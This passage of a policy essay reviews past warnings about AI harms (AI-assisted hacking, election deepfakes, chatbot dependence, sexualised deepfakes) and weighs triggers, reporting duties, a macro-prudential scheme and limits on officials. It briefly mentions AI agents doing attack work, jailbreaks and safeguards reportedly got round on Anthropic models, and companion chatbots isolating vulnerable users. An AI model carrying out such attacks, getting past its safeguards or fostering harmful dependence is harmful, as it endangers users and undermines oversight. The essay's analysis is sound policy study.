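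Ball, who helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, writes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that expert-level hacking by AI featured prominently in the plan because people had forecast it "for years". By the time the plan came out, developers and testing institutes were also measuring this ability, and OpenAI's cyber ratings have since risen to Critical.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database, lists published reports of attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected:

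| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | – |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

Some of this growth may reflect more interest in the subject, because the database counts reports rather than attacks. Only 57 of its 289 cases come from two or more independent publishers. But official statements also suggest growth. Switzerland has confirmed five attacks with AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the FBI warned in November 2026 that a freely available AI tool lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations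 against several targets at once. This is very close to what Brundage and colleagues predicted.

Other parts of their forecast are less certain. They expected attacks to be finely targeted and hard to trace to anyone. Google's analysts found that current AI attack tools are fast but leave signs that make them easier to spot.

The total damage is also disputed. Most of the 16 security, technology and insurance firms that Reuters surveyed about October 2026 reported a sharp rise in breaches, often between 30 and 100 per cent, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). But LB.ua's Ukrainian summary of the survey says that two firms, Sophos and Huntress, saw no more cases than a year earlier. A third, Rapid7, had 41 per cent more incidents but no more critical ones. The firms blame AI tools for the surge, but their figures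 don't show how many breaches would have happened without AI.

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues correctly forecast the type of danger, but it took longer to become common than their five-year period suggests. Anyone checking the forecast when that period ended in early 2023 would probably have called it a false alarm, since the database has only five reports for all of 2023.

The same report also warned that targeted propaganda and manipulated videos could make truthful public debate harder to sustain. By late 2026, there was far stronger evidence for its warning about hacking than for this one. The report left out indirect dangers such as mass unemployment, which it called "real, important, and urgent" but outside its scope, so it made no forecast about jobs that anyone could now check.

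### Emotional dependence on chatbots

People worried about attachment to chatbots long before language models existed. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a simple program that turned a person's statements into questions, as some therapists do. Ten years later he wrote that even brief use of the program could cause delusional thinking in ordinary people. He based this on what he had seen users do, and regulators had no product to regulate.

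Italy's data protection authority acted relatively early. In February 2023 it ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of the risk to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Most other authorities waited for reported deaths. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued that October, and other families brought similar cases. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies about their companion chatbots. A month later California passed a law requiring operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

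The warning was correct that some people would become deeply attached to chatbots. The lawsuits are evidence that this can be dangerous, but a claim in a lawsuit doesn't prove that a chatbot caused a death. Character.AI agreed to settle the Florida case in January 2026, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot caused the death. It is also unknown whether chatbots make people in general more or less lonely.

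### Sexualised deepfakes

Sexualised deepfakes have identifiable victims, so they are only partly a societal risk, but they are useful for judging authorities because good data came early. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who in 2017 posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace found about 14,700 deepfake videos online and reported that 96 per cent were pornography made without the subject's consent. Even Kapoor and Narayanan, who reject the alarm about elections, call such images a real danger.

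A few legislatures responded at once. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to deepfakes in 2019. The EU's AI Act of 2024 required labels on deepfakes but didn't ban sexualised ones, although a label does little to help a woman whose colleagues have seen the image. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of women and children. The EU then amended the Act to prohibit AI-generated intimate images of people who haven't consented and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, starting on 2 December 2026.

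The EU's ban came seven years after Deeptrace's count. The delay can't have been due to a lack of foresight or data, because anyone who looked in 2019 could see what most people were using the technology for. A duty to foresee harm would have achieved little here without a duty to respond to harm that people had already found.

### Hits, misses and open cases

In the table, a hit means the predicted harm happened broadly as described, and a miss means it did not happen in the period or with the model the warning was about.

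| Warning | Evidence at the time | What authorities did | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 will flood the internet with disinformation (2019) | Convincing sample texts | Nothing; OpenAI delayed full release by nine months | Miss |
| Deepfakes will distort the 2024 elections (2024) | Better tools and a few incidents | 15 American states passed laws that year; prosecution over the Biden call | Miss on scale; open for later elections |
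| AI will let more people carry out cyberattacks (2018) | Progress in other uses of AI | Testing, and a place in the US plan of 2025 | Hit, but slow to appear |
| People will become emotionally dependent on chatbots (1976) | One researcher's observations | Italy acted in 2023, most others after reported deaths | Hit for some individuals; open for society |
| People will use deepfakes for sexual abuse (2017–2019) | Thousands of existing videos | Some early laws; EU ban from December 2026 | Hit |

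A stricter reader could call the second case entirely unresolved, or say the last warning was hardly a forecast because the abuse had already begun.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

A successful warning can look like a false alarm, because people act on it and the harm never comes. The first way to tell them apart is to look at people who didn't take the precaution. About 160 million Americans never had the swine flu vaccine, and they had no epidemic either, so the vaccine can't explain why the disease failed to spread. The second is to check each step by which the precaution was supposed to prevent the harm. After governments restricted CFCs, levels of these gases in the air fell and the ozone layer began to recover, as expected if the chemists were right and the restrictions worked.

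The GPT-2 warning does poorly on the first test. In August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the full model, two Brown University graduates published their own copy of the same size. No wave of disinformation followed, and OpenAI's caution probably wasn't the reason, although few people may have known about the copy.

The 2024 elections are harder to judge. Platforms had made commitments on election safety, and Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering election questions late in the American campaign. The call in Biden's voice attracted so much attention partly because nobody repeated it. The fine may have deterred imitators, or they may have thought the trick didn't work. But cheap fakes also far outnumbered deepfakes in India and Bangladesh, where American state laws did not apply. Precautions may have helped, but they are unlikely to be the main reason the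 predicted surge in deepfakes did not happen.

Warnings can also do harm, as when warnings about the MMR vaccine led to a fall in vaccination. *Don't Panic Yet*, a Knight Institute paper on AI and elections, argues that alarm about AI could do similar harm by reducing people's trust in democracy. People who keep hearing that fakes are everywhere may stop believing genuine recordings too.

### Harms that nobody foresaw

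Any list of past warnings leaves out harms that nobody predicted. CFCs were in use for more than 40 years before anyone linked them to ozone loss, and their makers had promoted them as safe because they don't burn or poison people.

A precaution can also have unforeseen effects. The 1976 swine flu vaccine was associated with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis that doctors then understood poorly. Officials had compared the cost of the vaccine with that of an epidemic but had not expected this illness.

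It is hard to prove that nobody foresaw a harm, because so many people write about new technologies that a historian can find an early warning of almost any harm. Weizenbaum's remark about delusional thinking now looks prophetic, but a regulator in 1976 could not have picked it out of hundreds of other worries about computers. The European Environment Agency's editors were right to ask for the first *credible* warning, though credibility is also easier to judge in hindsight.

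### What five cases can support

Three of these five warnings came true, which is very little evidence of how often warnings about AI do so. Even if the five were a random sample, the long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. They are not a random sample, because people remember warnings that were famous or turned out to matter.

The cases suggest that people were fairly good at predicting what AI would be able to do, though not when. Language models learned to write convincing news stories, and image generators learned to imitate politicians, as predicted. But forecasters misjudged how society would react to these abilities. Similarly, biology specialists overestimated how much capable models would help novices in a laboratory.

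The three warnings that came true may have done so because the harms don't require many people to change their behaviour. A hacker can break into a hospital's computers without persuading anyone, and one person with an image generator can humiliate a classmate. Chatbot dependence requires a willing user, but each case involves only one. Distorting an election requires many voters to see a message, believe it and act on it, and rival messages can cancel its effect. This explanation fits all five cases, but it is easy to find some pattern in so few, so it needs testing on other warnings.

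The decline in junior hiring could provide such a test. It also depends on many separate decisions, but employers have a common reason to make the same one if AI does a trainee's work for less money. A forecaster who relied only on the failed predictions about elections might therefore worry too little about jobs, while one who relied only on the cyber record might be too confident that hiring will fall, because that record doesn't show how many firms will stop hiring people for a task once AI can do it. Employment hasn't collapsed yet, but that doesn't settle the matter, since the forecast about hacking looked equally weak five years after it appeared.

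## Which measures weak evidence can support

Officials have to decide what to do about entry-level jobs before they know whether the forecast about them will turn out like the one about hacking or the one about elections. They can allow for this uncertainty by choosing measures that do little damage if the forecast is wrong. The table lists the measures from lightest to heaviest. Its evidence column is based on the earlier calculation, in which preparing was justified at a much lower probability of harm than restricting was.

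| Measure | Burden, and how easily it ends | Evidence that would justify it | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and access to data | Mostly officials' time; can stop at once | A plausible account of how the harm could happen | A baseline, and whether anything is changing |
| Reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection | Some cost to companies; nobody can take back a disclosed secret | The same, plus signs that companies hold facts the public lacks | What developers and employers already know |
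| Trained staff and emergency plans | Public money; slow to rebuild after a cut | A credible chance of having to act faster than an authority can hire | Missing skills and powers, if officials rehearse |
| Conditional rules | Little until the condition occurs | An indicator that follows the harm reasonably well | Whether the warning is coming true |
| Limits on release or development | Possibly very high; firms and users may not return | Good evidence of serious harm, and that the limit would reduce it | Little, unless the limit applies only in some places |

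Expensive measures aren't always the hardest to reverse. A week's delay to a release may cost a developer millions, but its effects can end there, while a law that makes the developer publish its training methods costs little to obey, even though the methods can't be made secret again. Some cheap measures also have to start early. Officials can stop surveying clerical employers at any time, but if they skip the survey in 2026, they can't go back and conduct it in 2030.

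Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, call reporting duties extremely light. They write that a rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department one email every few months. That description omits the work needed to prepare the email, although developers already run most of the tests. Independent audits are a greater burden because outsiders need access to the systems and have to protect trade secrets. Protecting whistleblowers places little burden on employers, but California's SB 53 covers only staff whose job involves catastrophic risk, so it probably wouldn't protect an engineer who reported that a companion chatbot was isolating teenagers.

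One of the heavier measures comes from *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which proposes that developers release a frontier model only when the government can assure the public that it is safe and aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intended. Testers could at least try to show that a model meets that standard for cyberattacks. For effects on junior jobs or public debate, the standard would block almost every model, for the same reason that the British committee's proposal might. Officials would also learn little from refusing a release, since a model that nobody uses produces no data about its effects. They would learn more from a trial release in a few towns, like the one suggested for companion chatbots, and it would burden the developer less.

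### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to hold off on heavy regulation but start building the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody knows how. They also assume that a technology with major military uses will need some government oversight, and that competent institutions take years to build. A government that starts hiring only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late.

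Winter and Bullock think governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition, because amending a statute takes too long.

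The strategy is "radical" because it would have governments spend an "almost unlimited amount of money" on preparation, on the grounds that even a 5 per cent chance of helping would repay the cost many times over. But as the earlier worked example showed, this reasoning can justify almost any budget if the stakes are large enough. The supply of staff also limits preparation, because few people can test frontier models and governments compete for them with companies that pay far more. The specific proposals are more modest, such as a reserve of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency.

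Most of those proposals serve public safety and national security. Reports on how well a company guards its model weights contain no information about hiring, so an authority that wanted the same flexibility for employment would need labour economists and payroll records.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments may lose the option to restrain AI. Powerful hardware could spread, better algorithms could reduce the need for it, or a developer could release a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments might not notice when they pass the point of no return, so Barnett recommends that they act soon, through steps that impose relatively little burden today. This is a real gap in a strategy of preparation, because an expert agency with excellent data can do nothing about a model that anyone can run at home. But an appeal to a point of no return that nobody can see could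 justify any restriction at any time. Anyone who makes this argument should say which option is about to disappear and how the proposed step would preserve it.

Winter and Bullock say much less about when a government should stop preparing and act. When Bullock (2026) restated the case in July, a reader replied that deciding when to act was the harder problem.

### How a trigger works

One measure that weak evidence can support is a trigger, an observation specified in advance that requires an authority or developer to take a stated step. The trigger needs an indicator to watch, a threshold, a body that must respond, a required response and a date for reviewing it.

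American politicians have proposed several measures that would start or grow as unemployment rises. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes a bill from Senator Ron Wyden that would extend unemployment benefits from the usual maximum of 26 weeks to 52 if unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. Another bill would tax AI companies on the use of their models, at a rate that rises with unemployment. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* suggests cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption from AI passes defined thresholds.

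Making a policy depend on triggers partly answers the objection that the danger is imaginary. In Semafor's *Debatable*, the economist Ryan Bourne objects to creating an expensive basic income for "a labor-market apocalypse we haven't yet seen". In the same debate, Alex Bores, a New York politician, argues for payments that begin only when economic triggers are met, so they would never start if Bourne's doubts prove right.

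But the overall unemployment rate would be a poor indicator for junior jobs. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 make up 8 per cent of the American labour force and their unemployment rate doubles from 7 to 14 per cent. The national rate would rise by less than 0.6 points, from the 4.3 per cent that Bourne cites to about 4.9. Recent graduates could do very badly while the national rate stayed far below Wyden's 8.5 per cent.

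### A trigger for entry-level hiring

A trigger aimed at those graduates might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Hires aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, divided by hires of the same age in the least exposed, with a base period set at 100 |
| Threshold | 85 or lower for three quarters in a row |
| Responsible body | The statistics office publishes the index; the employment ministry must respond |
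| Required step | Within 30 days, demand hiring and usage data from large employers and developers; if a second source confirms the fall, fund 20,000 training places |
| Review | Funding ends after a year unless ministers renew it and publish their reasons |

The index counts hires because the gap in the American payroll data came mainly from reduced hiring, and because total employment reacts more slowly. Dividing by hires in less exposed jobs removes most of the effect of a general recession.

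Random variation can still set off the trigger. Suppose that when AI has no effect, chance pushes the index to 85 or lower in one quarter out of twenty. Over ten years the office would publish 40 figures, and a trigger that needed only one low quarter would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring three in a row cuts this to less than 0.5 per cent if each quarter is independent. In practice the risk would be higher, because whatever depresses hiring in one quarter often continues into the next. Waiting for three low quarters also means that a real collapse would get no response for at least nine months.

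That delay is tolerable for hiring, because employers take time to reorganise around AI. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that an attacker can skip that slow process, so a trigger for measures against cyberattacks might have to respond to a single test result.

Waiting doesn't rule out other lasting causes. If remote work has reduced junior hiring, the index will stay low for years whatever AI does. The required step should therefore make sense whether or not AI is the cause. A funded training place helps a graduate regardless of why firms stopped hiring, and the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* similarly favours a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. A tax on AI or a limit on its use in offices would need much better evidence of the cause, because neither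 would bring back jobs that remote work had removed.

The choice of data could also have decided whether a trigger set at 15 per cent went off in 2025. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* compares the August 2026 gap with 13 per cent a year earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 16 per cent in their November 2025 version, after allowing for shocks to individual firms, and their latest version puts the July 2025 gap at 15 per cent. The law would have to fix the formula beforehand and require the statistics office to keep publishing the old calculation alongside any new one.

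IO+'s *AI's real labor impact* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a fall of about 14 per cent in the rate at which young workers found jobs in exposed occupations, but no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports that South Korea lost 285,000 youth jobs in four years, 94 per cent of them in highly exposed industries. But South Korea also has fewer young people each year, so the number of jobs they hold would fall even if each person's chances of having one stayed the same. Benefit claims are an even weaker indicator, because only about one in four unemployed Americans receives benefits, according to Common Dreams' *AI Is Changing Work*.

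Once money depends on the index, people will try to influence it. According to The Indian Express, the Stanford economists' exposure ratings draw on research such as Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. A developer that expected to pay when the trigger went off could reclassify those uses or stop publishing the records. Officials can prevent this by fixing the list of exposed occupations in advance, though the list will slowly go out of date. Employers could give junior posts new titles, or delay hiring in the hope of getting a subsidised trainee. A bill from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would make large companies report AI-related layoffs, but a company may have some say in which layoffs count as AI-related, and layoff figures don't include jobs it never advertised.

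Officials can cheat too, by choosing a base year that suits them. Ministers who don't want to pay can choose a year when hiring was already poor, and a ministry that wants a bigger budget can choose a boom year. Giving the calculation to an independent statistics office, with publication dates set by law, removes much of that temptation. Legislators who set the threshold today have already seen the data, so they should say whether they expect it to be met immediately.

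In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes combining triggers with a review every three or six months, whether or not anything has happened. The regular reviews would help catch an indicator that has stopped working, but Xavier has not tested the scheme.

### What bank supervision offers

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes a much larger warning system, modelled on the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Macro-prudential supervisors look for dangers that build up across the financial system even when each bank seems sound. A comparable danger in AI would be a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Mehta's system would cover models that developers use internally.

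Testers and researchers would report dangerous abilities, thefts and signs of lost control to a public coordinator. It would pass each report to a standing group of experts with a plan already agreed. The coordinator would also score every model on three measures:

- "Compute-at-risk", a rough estimate of how much damage the model could do, is its training compute multiplied by its autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1.
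- Red-team hours are the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with less weight for testers who lack independence or full access.
- A robustness score from 0 to 1 records how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

In Mehta's invented example, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10²⁵, which is below the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so the coordinator uses the top of each plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25. That raises the result to about 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts the model in the strictest tier. Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the model, but only 588 count after weighting, and the tier requires 1,000. The model's robustness score is also too low. The developer must isolate the model further,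 stop giving it new users and tools, and pay for an independent evaluation.

The best idea here is to make the requirements stricter when information is kept secret. A labour ministry could borrow it by assuming the worst plausible figure for any large employer that withheld its hiring data. The thresholds are placeholders, and nobody has shown that 1,000 weighted hours of testing make a model safe. The system would also miss most societal harm. Its reports would cover persuasion, but its three scores would stay the same even if every accounting firm stopped taking trainees.

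Bodies that watch for financial crises have clearer duties than most AI authorities. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 to identify risks to American financial stability. Each voting member must tell Congress every year whether the government and industry are taking all reasonable steps to protect that stability and, if not, what more they should do. The European Systemic Risk Board issues warnings and recommendations, and recipients of a recommendation must act on it or explain why they haven't. The EU's scientific panel on AI can send alerts, but the Commission doesn't have to act on them. A duty to act or explain would make alerts harder to ignore without forcing anyone to restrict a model.

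These bodies can also learn from past crises. Luc Laeven and Fabián Valencia, economists at the International Monetary Fund, counted 151 banking crises between 1970 and 2017, so researchers could check which warning signs came before them. One of the best is credit that grows much faster than the economy. International guidance suggests that banks start building extra capital when the ratio of credit to national income is 2 percentage points above its long-run trend, and hold the maximum extra amount when it is 10 points above. Supervisors must publicly take the figure into account, but they don't have to follow it.

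Mehta proposes a similar index of how quickly frontier models are becoming more dangerous, but there are no past AI crises on which to base its threshold. He also acknowledges that AI has no balance sheet to audit, no market price that reflects a developer's risk and no central bank to limit the damage afterwards. The system might look rigorous without the conditions that make bank supervision work. He proposes testing the measures in exercises before relying on them. Until those tests succeed, a high score is a good reason to investigate a model but a weak reason to ban it. Officials have somewhat better evidence on junior jobs, because economists have decades of hiring data that include several recessions.

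### Limits on officials

Letting officials act quickly on thin evidence also makes it easier for them to act for bad reasons. In an October 2026 commentary, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the US government can already block a frontier model without publishing its reasons, meeting a threshold or allowing an appeal. A president could use that power to punish a company for a model he considered "too woke".

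In the main example, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June 2026 requiring a licence before any foreign person could use the company's Mythos and Fable models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Mondaq's *License To Model* says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which warns that the department could do the same to any future model.

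Cato overstates its case by saying that no specific statute binds the executive, because the letter cited a 2018 export control law. But Mondaq describes using that law to restrict access to a model as novel. The danger may also have been real. Outsiders can't judge, because the letter was private and ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* noted days later that some of its details were still unpublished.

Publishing its reasons would have helped, although a full explanation might have helped attackers get around the safeguards. The department could have published the legal basis, the test it applied and an end date, and given the technical details to a judge. Officials can publish a respectable reason that isn't the real one, so someone independent must be able to check the stated reason.

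Courts can do that if they have a standard to apply. In 2014 the Financial Stability Oversight Council placed the insurer MetLife under stricter supervision. A federal judge overturned the decision in March 2016, partly because the council had departed from its own published guidance without explaining why. That case took more than a year, while the controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. When a product changes quickly, a judge's power to suspend an order within days matters more than a final ruling. The 2018 export law makes such a suspension difficult to get, because it exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review.

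Restrictions can outlast their expiry dates. The main American export-control law expired in August 2001, but President George W. Bush declared an emergency and kept the controls in force until Congress passed the 2018 law that the department later used against Anthropic. An expiry date therefore needs a rule that stops officials from reimposing the same measure under another legal power without new evidence. Mehta would make legislators periodically reauthorise his whole system, but a lapse could also end the monitoring. It would be better to let the restrictions expire and continue collecting data, since a gap in the data would make the next decision harder.

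A right to challenge a measure helps only those in a position to use it. A company that depends on official goodwill may prefer to negotiate, and a hospital that loses access to a model may have no standing to complain. People who want an authority to act also need a way to be heard. A right to petition the authority, with a deadline for a reasoned answer, would help graduates as well as developers.

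Winter and Bullock answer concerns about abuse by arguing that collecting information and hiring experts give officials few ways to coerce anyone. They deliberately leave broader emergency powers out of their plan and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. Their reply is convincing for surveys and statistics, but less so if the politicians are the ones abusing the power. Mehta points out that even information can be dangerous, because a hostile government could inherit a reporting system that companies joined voluntarily. He would limit by law what officials may do with the reports and keep model weights and user data out of them. The hiring index needs little more than totals, which would be hard to use against a particular developer.

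The government has taken some steps towards clarity. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said on 4 November that it would soon set out all the laws that apply to AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that the task force is also considering independent audits. Companies would learn from a list of laws which powers exist, but not when officials will use them.

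A trigger with a published formula would answer much of Cato's complaint, because anyone could check whether officials had acted too early or ignored a threshold. Such a trigger wouldn't cover a danger nobody had thought to list. Authorities will probably want emergency power for unlisted dangers, and that power most needs a short time limit and a judge who can suspend it.
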